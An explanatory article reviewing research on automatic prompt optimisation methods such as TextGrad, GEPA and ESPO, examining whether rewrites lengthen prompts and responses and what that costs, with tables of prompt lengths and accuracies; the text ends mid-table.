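# Why automatic prompt optimisation can lengthen prompts and reasoning, and what a brevity signal does about it

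## How one language model rewrites another's prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation methods use language models to write and revise the instructions given to another language model. A person supplies a task, some example questions with known answers, and a first version of the instructions. A program then tests that version on the questions, collects the mistakes and asks a language model for a better version, usually many times over. The weights of the model that answers the questions, which are the numbers set during training, stay fixed, so the approach also works with commercial models whose weights customers never see.

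Several research groups argue that automatic prompt optimisation has an unwanted side effect. Instructions accumulate in the prompt, and the model responds by writing far more reasoning than the task needs.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI charges separate rates for input and output tokens. Anthropic estimates in *Pricing* that a 10-kilobyte web page is about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. Anthropic also warns that the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same passage, so token counts from different models are not directly comparable.

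A system prompt is the text that comes before every question a user asks. It may set a role, a procedure or a format for the answer. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and the classic way to get it is to put "Think step by step" in the prompt.

### One update, step by step

An update involves three roles, which may fall to one model or to several. The target model answers the questions, the evaluator criticises the answers, and the optimiser rewrites the system prompt in the light of the criticism. Shah, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *CROP*, write the cycle in a notation that fits most methods of this kind, with p for the system prompt, x for a question and y for its correct answer:

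- ŷ = M(x; p): the target model M produces the answer ŷ.
- g = E(p, x, ŷ, y): the evaluator E compares ŷ with y and writes a critique g.
- p′ = O(p, {g}): the optimiser O takes the old prompt and the critiques from a whole batch of questions, and writes the new prompt p′.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) applied this cycle to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the target model, and the stronger GPT-4o served as evaluator and optimiser. The first system prompt consisted of a notice that a maths question was coming, an instruction to think step by step, and a format for the last line.

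In each round, the target model answered three training questions. The evaluator criticised each answer in one call, then used the prompt, the answer and the criticism in a second call to produce advice on how to change the prompt. This advice, g in the notation, is usually called a textual gradient, because in the numerical training of a neural network the gradient shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The program joined the pieces of advice end to end and passed them to the optimiser with the current prompt and an instruction that was essentially to incorporate the criticisms and produce a new version.

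After twelve rounds and 36 randomly drawn questions, the optimiser had replaced "Think step by step" in the prompt with instructions to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps, explain each calculation in detail, verify each step and re-check the arithmetic. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1%.

None of the three expressions includes a token count. An evaluator's task is to explain why answers are wrong, which gives it no more grounds to criticise a correct answer of 600 tokens than a correct answer of 60, though it could in principle remark that an answer rambles.

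### Keeping or dropping the new prompt

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, distinguish two ways to choose the next prompt. Under naive selection, the new prompt replaces the old one even if it is worse. Under validated selection, the program tests one or more rewrites on held-out examples not used in the critiques, and keeps the best rewrite only if it beats the current prompt.

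The GSM8K experiment used validated selection, meaning that after every round the program ran the new prompt on a validation set and adopted it only if the score improved. The short code sample that Yuksekgonul and colleagues print beside the experiment omits this check, so anyone who copies it gets naive selection. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) turned the check off for part of their work in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* because it had not improved validation performance in their own runs. Results reported for "TextGrad" in two papers may therefore come from different procedures.

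It is unclear how much the check helps. Across eight ways of generating prompts and three test sets, Melcer and colleagues found no significant gain from validation, but this is weak evidence against a benefit because they ran only five validated trials per setting, compared with thirty naive ones. They then ran more trials on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, with an evaluator that had to judge answers without the answer key. Choosing among five rewrites beat naive selection (p = 0.0014, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap), while checking a single rewrite against the current prompt, as TextGrad does each round, did not (p = 0.44). The benefit in that setting seems to have come more from having several drafts to choose from than from rejecting bad ones.

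The same experiments suggest that the word "gradient" is not literal. When the researchers put false answers in the evaluator's answer key, accuracy after optimisation did not fall significantly, whereas a neural network trained on false labels learns them. A critique is better thought of as text that triggers a rewrite than as a measured direction of improvement.

### ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA

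The idea of a gradient in words comes from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023). Its method, ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients), runs each prompt on 64 examples and collects only the errors. For every group of four errors, the evaluator gives four reasons why the prompt could have failed. The optimiser writes one edit per reason, and a further call paraphrases each edit twice. ProTeGi then draws eight candidates per parent prompt at random and uses beam search, carrying the best four prompts into the next round. To reduce the number of calls, it treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem and uses more of its test examples on candidates that have done well so far. It selects prompts by F1, a classification score that balances false alarms against misses.

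ProTeGi was tested on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech in comments, lies in statements, sarcasm in tweets, and attempts to make a model break its own rules. One rewrite replaced the question of whether a text is hate speech with a longer one about language that targets people for their religion, gender or other personal characteristics, but the required answer was still one word. ProTeGi's experiments can therefore provide evidence about prompts but almost none about responses.

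TextGrad extended the idea to any system of connected model calls, and its inventors also applied it to computer code, drug molecules and radiotherapy plans. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*. When optimising prompts, TextGrad carries one candidate forward and selects on validation accuracy. On Object Counting, another of its test tasks, the validation set has 100 examples, and TextGrad accepts a rewrite that gets one more of them right than its predecessor, regardless of length.

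*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser, short for Genetic-Pareto, that much later work uses as a comparison. A single "reflection" call takes the current prompt, a record of the target model's attempts, the scores, and any text the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error messages, and returns a new prompt. This call combines E and O in the notation above. GEPA has no separate critique step, so Ding and colleagues class it as free of textual gradients.

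GEPA selects prompts in more steps than TextGrad does. A rewritten prompt must first outscore the original on the small batch of examples used to write it. If it does, GEPA scores it on every example in a validation set. To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA lists the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation example and removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every example. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that have the top score on more examples. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

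The list of leaders is a Pareto front, meaning that no other prompt beats any of its members on every measure. Other work in this literature usually measures accuracy and cost, but GEPA's front uses scores on individual validation examples and leaves cost out. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues kept the rest of the method constant and got an average gain of 12.4 points when they chose prompts to revise from this front, 6.1 when they always revised the best prompt so far, and 5.1 with beam search.

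The optimisers in these experiments therefore choose which prompts to keep by F1, validation accuracy or a task score. This is accuracy-only optimisation, in which neither the feedback nor the selection takes account of length. Length is ignored because of the chosen objectives. TextGrad and GEPA could take it into account, since TextGrad accepts objectives in plain language and GEPA works with any score between 0 and 1.

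### What the extra tokens cost

Prompt length is the number of tokens in the system prompt, which the customer pays for as input on every call. Response length is the number of tokens the target model generates, including its chain of thought, and the customer pays for them as output. These can include reasoning the user never sees. For example, Google's output price covers hidden thinking tokens, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026).

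Suppose optimisation adds 800 tokens to a system prompt and 460 to the average response. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. Over a million calls, the longer prompt adds 800 × $2 = $1,600 to the bill and the longer responses add 460 × $10 = $4,600.

Prompt caching changes the first figure. The provider stores the processed form of text that recurs across calls, such as a system prompt, and charges less when a later call reuses it. On both of these models, a cache read costs $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary input price.

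| Extra cost per million calls | 800 more prompt tokens | 460 more response tokens | Prompt's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $1,600 | $4,600 | 26% |
| Every call reads the prompt from the cache | $80 | $4,600 | 1.7% |

The second row is a limit that a busy service approaches. Writing text to Anthropic's five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the input price, so a service that receives one call an hour would pay to write the cache again on every call and spend more than it would without caching.

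At these prices, one response token costs as much as five uncached prompt tokens or a hundred cached ones. Adding 800 tokens to the prompt therefore pays for itself if it shortens the average response by 160 tokens without caching, or by 8 tokens with caching. A longer prompt can even cost less to send than a shorter one, because prompts below a minimum length can't be cached. That minimum is 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If Sonnet 5.5 had the same minimum, a 100-token prompt would cost $200 per million calls, while a 900-token prompt read from the cache would cost $90.

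So prompt length accounts for the smaller part of the cost in this example, and caching removes nearly all of that part. A longer prompt therefore raises the cost mainly if it also makes responses longer. Response length also directly affects how long the user waits, as Shah and colleagues note.

### The three links of the claim

Shah and colleagues state that the optimiser keeps adding instructions, the prompt grows, and the longer prompt makes the target model reason at greater length. Any one of these three claims could be false while the other two are true.

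The chain begins with the critiques, which supposedly tend to call for more instructions. Testing this requires sorting the critiques and the edits into additions, deletions and replacements, and counting each kind. A long final prompt is not enough evidence, because an optimiser can pad a prompt even when the critique called only for a correction.

The next step in the argument is that prompts therefore grow over successive rewrites. A simple token count before and after rewriting can test this, but it should include only the prompts that survive selection. Long drafts rejected at validation use compute during the optimisation run but none afterwards.

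The last step, from longer prompts to longer answers, is the hardest to establish. It requires comparing the same target model's response lengths on the same questions under the old and new prompts, and even a clear increase does not show what caused it. TextGrad's GSM8K prompt grew because it gained instructions to explain each calculation in detail and re-check it. A model that follows those instructions will write more, however short they are. An instruction to give only the final number also lengthens a prompt, but it shortens the response. Separating the effect of prompt length from that of content requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed. The starting prompt also matters because TextGrad's already asked for step-by-step reasoning, which leaves less room for responses to lengthen than a prompt that asks only for the answer.

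## The argument that critiques add instructions, and tests of it

An evaluator explains mistakes in words, and the easiest fix to describe is usually an addition, such as an extra step or a rule for an awkward case. Shah and colleagues build on this observation, arguing that evaluators respond to failures by prescribing more logic and longer instructions, which the optimiser writes into the prompt. Because the objective ignores length, removing these additions does not in itself improve the score. They contrast this with numerical machine learning, where developers routinely penalise large weights to keep a model from becoming needlessly complex. Prompt optimisation had no standard equivalent, and CROP supplies one by adding a second critique about length.

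The wording of their accuracy critique suggests that the pull towards additions could be strong. The only goal is a better correctness score, and the evaluator is told to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent". The program requests this critique for every response in a batch, including the correct ones. When an answer is correct, the evaluator has no error to explain but must still propose an improvement, and extra checking or detail is an obvious suggestion.

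Shah and colleagues do not count how many critiques contained requests for additions, deletions or replacements, so their argument rests on plausibility. Other researchers have tested parts of it, mostly while studying something else.

### Why selection rarely removes a useless rule

TextGrad and GEPA both keep a rewritten prompt only if it scores higher than its predecessor. They therefore reject both the deletion of a redundant rule and the addition of a useless one, since neither changes accuracy. Selection by itself favours neither change, so any tendency towards longer prompts must come from something else.

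One possible explanation is that a rewrite usually changes several things at once. If a draft with one helpful rule and four useless ones wins, all five rules enter the prompt, and removing the four later brings no reward. The other possible explanation is that some drafts win by luck. If most drafts are longer than the prompts they revise, most of these lucky winners will be longer too.

On a small validation set, a rewritten prompt can easily score higher than the original by chance. With 30 examples and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or about 8 points, and a single example changes the score by 3.3 points. Testing both prompts on the same examples removes some of this noise, because both will get the easy ones right. But suppose a rewrite adds a useless rule, and there are six examples that exactly one of the two prompts gets right.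 If each prompt is equally likely to be the correct one on each example, independently of the others, the rewrite will be correct on at least four of the six with a probability of 22/64. A loop that adopts every apparent improvement would then accept about a third of such rewrites.

In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for GEPA. They describe GEPA as choosing among about ten candidates on about 30 examples, and warn that a verbose prompt may rank first because of noise. Luck tends to inflate the winning score more when there are more candidates. If ten equally good prompts had independent errors, the best score would on average overstate the winner's true accuracy by about 13 points. The actual gap is smaller because real candidates answer the same questions and share many errors.

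Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy on its own. They added a vote to GEPA that compares the prompts on 20 random resamples of the validation set and picks the one that comes first most often. Over seven benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.5%, but average prompt length fell only 3%, from 1,878 to 1,816 characters. This was a single run, and resampling the same 30 examples cannot measure how the prompts would do on others, so a larger validation set might have a bigger effect. Still, the result fits the reasoning above that the bias towards length comes from the drafts, and that noisy selection passes it on rather than creating it.

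### Seeing only a few errors at a time

Liu and colleagues partly attribute the problem to GEPA reflecting on only three to eight random errors per round. They argue that until it has processed every kind of error, it writes rules that address symptoms, and these rules accumulate and may contradict each other.

To estimate how long this lasts, they use the coupon-collector problem, the classic puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. Suppose that n errors fall into K patterns, that the rarest pattern contains r errors, and that each round shows the optimiser m errors drawn at random. The chance that T rounds miss the rarest pattern is (1 − r/n)^(mT), which is at most e^(−mTr/n). No other pattern is easier to miss, so the chance of missing at least one of the K patterns is at most K times this figure. Setting that limit equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving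 for T gives:

T = n · ln(K/δ) / (m · r)

With 20 errors, five patterns, two errors in the rarest pattern, three errors per round and a 5% risk, this comes to 20 × ln(100) / (3 × 2), or about 15 rounds.

Fifteen rounds are enough under these assumptions, but fewer may be enough in practice. Liu and colleagues print one real set of errors, 16 misjudged tweets that fall into patterns of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The formula gives 13 rounds for this set, but a direct calculation shows that nine rounds give a 95% chance of seeing every pattern, and that the average number needed is between four and five. The derivation also assumes that the errors stay the same from round to round, although each new prompt changes which questions the target model gets wrong. It covers only which errors the optimiser is shown, so whether a partial view produces longer prompts has to be tested empirically.

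The evidence on that question is mixed. On the tweets, Liu and colleagues varied how many errors they showed their own optimiser. The final prompt had 1,015 characters with three errors, 1,148 with eight, 1,100 with fifteen and 774 with all of them. Only the last step shortened the prompt much, and the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. When they gave GEPA a full diagnosis of all its errors and changed nothing else, the average prompt over seven benchmarks shrank by 2%, from 1,878 to 1,843 characters, and accuracy improved by 2.3 points. Showing an optimiser only some of the errors may therefore reduce accuracy, but it explains very little of the length of GEPA's prompts.

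The diagnosis of the 16 tweets suggests why. The model proposed a fix for each of the five patterns, and all five fixes were rules to write into the prompt. One rule, for example, was that "top" lists express positive sentiment even when the tweet states them as fact. An evaluator that sees every error can organise its advice better, but the advice may still be to add instructions.

More examples per update don't reliably lead to better prompts either. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) gave an optimiser one, three or five examples per update, keeping the number of updates the same, on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Accuracy on held-out questions was highest with one example on three tasks, with three examples on three, and with five on two. Each setting had only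 three trials, so some of these rankings are probably due to chance, but they give no sign that using more examples generally helps.

### Do language models prefer to add?

If critiques and rewrites add more than they remove, the cause may be a general tendency of language models. Psychologists reported in 2021 that people asked to improve an object, a plan or a text tend to add to it and overlook what they could take away. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) adapted some of these experiments for language models, repeating most of them hundreds or thousands of times.

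In one task, the model had to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing a single letter, and "abba" and "bb" were equally good answers. In another, it had to make two towers of toy bricks, one of five and one of four, the same height with as few pieces as possible. The researchers also asked it to improve a soup recipe and either its own or, supposedly, someone else's summary of an encyclopedia article.

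| Task and additive outcome | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palindrome from "abb": added a letter | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% (405B) | – |
| Uneven towers: added a brick | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% (70B) | – |
| Soup with 5 ingredients: only added | 100% | 100% | 99.9% (70B) | – |
| Soup with 50 ingredients: only added | 27.5% | 2.5% | 0% (70B) | – |
| Own summary: made it longer | 1.6% | 40.8% | – | 59.4% |
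| Someone else's summary: made it longer | 38.4% | 39.4% | – | 75.1% |

Some models usually subtracted on certain tasks. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick 98% of the time, and it removed a banana, chocolate or pineapple from a ham and cheese sandwich every time without adding anything. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually shortened the summaries. Editing a summary is the task most like editing a prompt, so this counts against a universal preference for adding.

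The soup task resembles prompt optimisation in a different way, because it is an open request to improve a list. All three models almost always only added ingredients to a list of five, but they removed some from a list of fifty in most of their answers. Claude both added and removed ingredients in 87% of its answers for the longest list. If optimisers treat instructions the same way, they should mostly add to a two-sentence prompt, and additions should make up a smaller share of their edits as the prompt grows.

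These are old models and toy tasks. The system prompt also told the models to imagine being "a regular person" answering a question for a scientific study, which may have encouraged them to imitate human habits. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and more careful test in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*. They preregistered their hypotheses and compared people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on two kinds of task, making a pattern symmetrical and editing a summary. Both models added more often than people did. People added less when removal was quicker, whereas GPT-4 added more. GPT-4o behaved like people on the summaries, but on the patterns it added just as often whether or not removal was quicker.

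Uhler and colleagues also varied the wording of the request. In the summary task, both models made more additions when the instruction used a positive verb than when it used a neutral one. The standard requests in prompt optimisation are positive. Shah and colleagues, for example, tell the optimiser to "improve" the system prompt. A request to "revise" it might draw fewer additions, which would be easy to test. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and results differed between models in both sets of experiments, so current optimisers may not behave in the same way.

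### Evaluators and long answers

An evaluator's bias toward long answers could also lead to added instructions. When grading without an answer key, a biased evaluator could judge a short, correct response incomplete and write a critique requesting more detail. Measurements from 2026 show that this bias exists in some models and is usually modest.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a test of five judges (language models that grade or compare answers) on pairs in which one answer contained extra filler. Three, including a Llama model, preferred the padded answer, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer had lost real content, all five correctly chose the longer one in 88% to 100% of cases.

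The multilingual benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (2026) also found differences between models. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than human annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less. When the annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

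In two studies of specialised tasks, length mattered less. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a set of medical models, compared two systems on 516 questions and found correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 between a judge's preference and the relative length of the answers, which account for about 2% of the variation. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found a correlation between length and score of at most 0.15 for every model. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but scored no higher.

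None of these studies looked at what judges would ask a writer to change, which is a different task from grading an answer. Their results also have little bearing on experiments such as TextGrad's on GSM8K, which use an answer key to determine correctness. Still, they suggest that the choice of evaluator could affect whether critiques include requests for more text.

### What happens when the critiques are wrong

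If the optimiser learned a specific rule from every error, the content of the critiques would matter a great deal. Melcer and colleagues tested this by corrupting or removing the information that critiques rely on. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role, and the tasks were Web of Lies, GPQA Diamond (a set of expert science questions), and arithmetic with newly invented operators. The starting prompt was a single plain request, such as to answer the multiple-choice question. Each trial made ten updates, using three questions per update, in one pass through 30 training questions.

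The researchers produced false answer keys by moving each science answer to the next option, drawing random answers for Web of Lies, and changing each arithmetic result by a random number between −10 and 10. The critiques then often explained errors that the target model had not made. In twelve comparisons across the three tasks, accuracy after optimisation with a false key was never significantly lower than with the true key.

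The experiments are good evidence against large, widespread harm from false keys, but they leave room for smaller effects and provide little evidence about validated selection. Comparing two sets of 30 naive trials would have detected a large drop, meaning 0.8 standard deviations, 79% of the time, but comparing two sets of five validated trials would have detected it only 12% of the time. The four comparisons on each task together had a 96% chance of detecting at least one drop if all four were that large. False answers did cause trouble in one case of validated selection. On the arithmetic task, using a false validation key to choose prompts led to worse results than using a true one (p = 0.024).

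Omitting the answer key was worse than using a random one, but only on Web of Lies. Claude's typical mistake in these puzzles is to say that nobody can tell who is lying. A random key will usually contradict that answer, as a true key would, so it probably led to the same advice to keep trying. Without a key, the optimiser was probably less likely to treat the answer as a mistake.

Some of the gains did not require critiques. In another condition, the optimiser received only the current prompt and a request to rewrite it for better quality and accuracy. These rewrites significantly raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, but not on Web of Lies. Rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning brought no significant gain on any task, so the rewrites' gains seem to have come from the content they added. Critiques also helped, since optimisation with them outperformed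 the rewrites without them on Web of Lies and the arithmetic.

Melcer and colleagues then extended training to 100 updates, so that the optimiser saw each of the 30 questions ten times. If the prompt had gained a useful rule from every error, accuracy on those questions should have risen steadily, even if the rules didn't help on other questions. In five trials per task, accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. When the answer keys were false, the target model did not learn the false answers either. The optimiser may have kept adding rules throughout, but if so, they had little effect.

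The researchers' explanation is that optimisation mostly supplies general advice, such as to reason step by step, follow the format, avoid answering "unknown", or be concise so that the response does not hit the length limit. It rarely includes an insight from a particular question. They also note that their plateau conflicts with older work, in which prompts kept improving over many steps, and suggest that recent models write a fairly complex prompt at the first attempt. If so, much of a prompt's growth could come in one jump rather than from rules added one by one in response to errors. The evidence comes from one model and one implementation, and the results varied a lot between trials.

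### A long prompt taken apart

Melcer and colleagues also traced the origin of one unusually successful prompt for Web of Lies. It ran to about 80 lines in eight sections, which covered topics such as how to organise the facts, test assumptions and verify each deduction. They tested the prompt with each section removed in turn, then tested each section alone, running every version five times. Only the third section had a clear effect on accuracy. It told the target model never to accept "unknown" prematurely because these puzzles always have definitive answers.

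That claim is false, since in some of the puzzles a character's honesty is impossible to determine. Such cases are uncommon, so a model that refuses to answer "unknown" gains more than it loses. The rule came from an evaluator grading without an answer key. In one batch, where the target model had answered "unknown" throughout, the evaluator asserted that all three characters in one puzzle told the truth, although the honesty of one could not be determined. The next call generalised this to all such puzzles. When the evaluator had the true answers, the resulting prompts typically contained milder advice to try several approaches first. Claude often followed that advice only partly, gave up early and scored lower.

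The critique behind this rewrite is a rare printed example of what an optimiser receives, and it closely fits Shah and colleagues' description. All eight of its recommendations are to add or emphasise something, including specific techniques, verification steps, a warning against "unknown", and visual aids such as graphs. Seven of the eight sections had no clear effect on accuracy, so most of the length was apparently unnecessary. The extra text was kept because it came in the same rewrite as a rule that worked.

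Later rewrites of the prompt removed material as well as adding it. Melcer and colleagues print the version from two rewrites before the final one, which already has the same eight sections. Over those two rewrites, the optimiser made many rules more detailed and more insistent, for example by changing "IMPORTANT" to "CRITICAL". But it also replaced advice to split a puzzle into connected parts and to look for deductions that must hold whatever else is true with new tips for getting past dead ends. So even when critiques contain only requests for additions, an optimiser that rewrites the whole prompt may replace some of the old material. This is one prompt from one task, so it cannot show how common such replacement is.

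### When accuracy feedback asks for brevity

An evaluator that considers only accuracy can still recommend shorter responses if length causes errors. In Melcer and colleagues' experiments, responses were limited to 5,000 tokens, and a response that ran out of tokens before reaching its answer counted as wrong. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a program looks for the answer after the word "Answer:", so misplaced text can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

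This helps to explain the prompts that Shah and colleagues obtained from ordinary TextGrad, without their length critique. The starting prompts for GSM8K, Object Counting and LogiQA (a set of logic exam questions) contained little more than a task description and a format for the last line. The optimised prompts kept both in some form and added to them. The GSM8K prompt gained instructions to define variables, track units, consider hidden assumptions and double-check the arithmetic, but also to be "extremely concise" and avoid conversational filler. The Object Counting prompt gained little except stricter formatting and an instruction to keep the response as concise as possible to ensure proper parsing. The LogiQA prompt grew into a five-step procedure with detailed criteria for judging each option, though it also included an instruction to keep the analysis concise.

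All three prompts support the claim that accuracy critiques add instructions, although the starting prompts contained almost nothing to delete. The added instructions did not always call for more reasoning, since each prompt also gained a request to be concise.

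## How prompt length changes during optimisation

Optimisers that read the target model's mistakes before rewriting its prompt usually make the prompt longer. The increase ranges from about a quarter for one prompt to more than thirtyfold for another, depending on how much the starting prompt already contained and how the optimiser writes its drafts. Researchers record length in tokens, characters or words, so ratios are easier to compare across studies than raw counts.

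### Growth over successive rewrites

Agrawal and colleagues print five prompts from one GEPA run on PUPA, a test in which the target model must rewrite a private query so that an outside model can help without learning about the user. The starting prompt had 25 words and scored 82.3. Candidate 2 had about 420 words and scored 91.0, candidate 4 had about 600 and scored 94.4, and candidate 5 had about 640 and scored 94.7. Candidate 11, the best prompt of the run, had about 860 words.

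Candidate 2 was already about half as long as the final prompt and achieved most of the improvement. This fits Melcer and colleagues' suggestion that recent models write a fairly complex prompt on the first attempt. The later versions mostly restate the same principles in more detail and add examples, some of which seem to come from individual training queries. The final prompt includes the names of a person and a software system as examples of what to remove.

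*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) tracked prompt tokens and accuracy at every iteration. Its method, RPT, runs the target model on the whole training set, sorts the errors into recurring types, and gives the optimiser a report on them and all earlier reports. The target model was GPT-4.1, and the tasks were HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several passages), LiveBench-Math, and Formula (calculations with financial data).

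Prompts tended to lengthen throughout the run on all three tasks, but accuracy on held-out examples rose early on HotpotQA and Formula and then roughly levelled off. On LiveBench-Math, accuracy rose overall but fluctuated, and some later, longer prompts did worse than earlier, shorter ones. RPT returns the version with the best held-out score, so the final prompt may leave out some of the late growth. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the chosen prompts raised test scores from 55.5 to 68.4 on HotpotQA, from 58.1 to 70.5 on LiveBench-Math and from 72.3 to 84.0 on Formula.

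RPT's prompts grew even though its design avoids two of the supposed causes of growth. Its optimiser receives a summary of errors from the whole training set, whereas GEPA's receives only a few errors at a time. RPT's optimiser is also instructed to prefer "revising, merging, deleting, or reorganizing existing instructions" to adding broad new rules, and to avoid redundancy.

The HotpotQA prompt grew from about 70 words to about 560. Roughly 60 of those words define a scale for reporting confidence, because RPT also tries to make the model's stated confidence match its accuracy. Many of the others specify the exact form of an answer, such as when to include "City of" in a place name. Such rules can raise scores on a benchmark that compares answers with a reference, but they may do little for someone who just wants to know the answer. The prompt also contains three separate instructions to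 give the minimal span of text as the answer.

Ding and colleagues found that prompts could reach about 2,000 tokens when they ran TextGrad on algebra problems without checking that each rewrite improved validation accuracy. They warn that growing prompts leave less room for training examples in the optimiser's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. This effect is probably small because, as they describe the update, the call that writes the textual gradient includes the prompt only once per batch, and 2,000 tokens would fill less than 2% of the 128,000-token window. Each example adds about 700 tokens of the target model's reasoning.

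### Weak and detailed starting prompts

Liu and colleagues compared GEPA with their own optimiser, ESPO, starting from bad prompts. For each task, they tested a small pool of prompts on 30 examples and kept the least accurate. The PUPA prompt, for instance, told the model to refuse to answer. They wanted to see whether an optimiser could recover from a bad start, since good starting prompts leave little room for improvement and make optimisers hard to tell apart.

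The table gives the length of each prompt in characters, with test accuracy in brackets. The target model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet (sentiment) | 609 (37.6%) | 1,279 (68.6%) | 774 (74.8%) |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 57 (23.2%) | 1,163 (89.6%) | 766 (94.5%) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 110 (32.6%) | 660 (96.8%) | 660 (96.8%) |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 89 (25.8%) | 2,845 (44.0%) | 1,008 (44.8%) |
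| ScoNe (logical inference) | 381 (49.0%) | 1,948 (85.0%) | 1,124 (89.4%) |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 187 (48.0%) | 2,736 (53.6%) | 1,934 (62.4%) |
| PUPA (privacy) | 67 (1.6%) | 2,518 (58.8%) | 765 (60.0%) |
| Average | 214 (31.1%) | 1,878 (70.9%) | 1,004 (74.7%) |

Some growth was almost unavoidable here because the starting prompt was a 67-character instruction to refuse. An optimiser has to replace it with a description of the task, and any useful description is likely to be longer. ESPO made the average prompt nearly five times as long, even though some of its drafts merge or remove rules, and GEPA made it nearly nine times as long.

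ESPO's results suggest that GEPA's prompts can be longer than necessary. On PUPA, ESPO matched GEPA's score with a prompt less than a third as long (765 characters against 2,518). The length ratio was similar on HotpotQA, but on GSM8K the two methods ended with the same prompt length and accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested smaller target models, with longer starting prompts for most tasks. With Gemma 3 12B, most of these prompts already worked fairly well. Excluding PUPA, where the starting prompt was still the instruction to refuse, GEPA's prompts were on average about three times as long as the starting prompts (1,753 characters against 591) and no more accurate (62.7% against 63.6%).

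Liu and colleagues state that they ran every optimiser from scratch for each target model. But on four of the seven tasks, GEPA's prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 14B and Qwen3 32B have exactly the same number of characters. If these are the same prompts, they provide only one measurement of growth per task, and Gemma's results may be poor because the optimiser wrote the prompts for another model.

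In a study of scientific reasoning, a more detailed starting prompt was also associated with less growth. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a simplified variant of GEPA on expert science questions from GPQA and on algebra proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. Their starting prompt for algebra already explained how to plan and structure a proof. The final prompts were often about twice as long, with new advice on particular theorems and common formatting mistakes.

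With DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used for the optimisation, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 100% on algebra and from 88.9% to 94.4% on GPQA. Pandey and colleagues take the growth in prompt length as a sign that models probably need detailed prompts to reason at their best. But their percentages are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 questions and that the model gained only three correct answers on algebra and two on GPQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same with the final prompts as with the starting ones on both tests.

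An optimiser can also produce a shorter prompt than a person would. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a recommender system in which a language model writes a profile of each user's tastes. The best of seven handwritten prompts was about 6,000 tokens long, while one optimised with MIPROv2, which searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples, was about 2,000. Among the handwritten prompts, language-model judges found that the longest produced the most factual and coherent profiles, but a shorter one produced the most specific.

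### Growth depends on how the optimiser writes drafts

*CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) compares its optimiser with three others on five tasks. All four optimisers drew on the same pool of starting prompts, and each ran three times per task. The lengths below are average word counts, including any worked examples, for prompts written for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Prompts | Average length | Average accuracy |
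|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 32 words | 69.9% |
| EvoPromptGA | 29 words | 74.6% |
| OPRO | 46 words | 74.1% |
| CAPO | 199 words | 82.9% |
| PromptWizard | 738 words | 39.6% |

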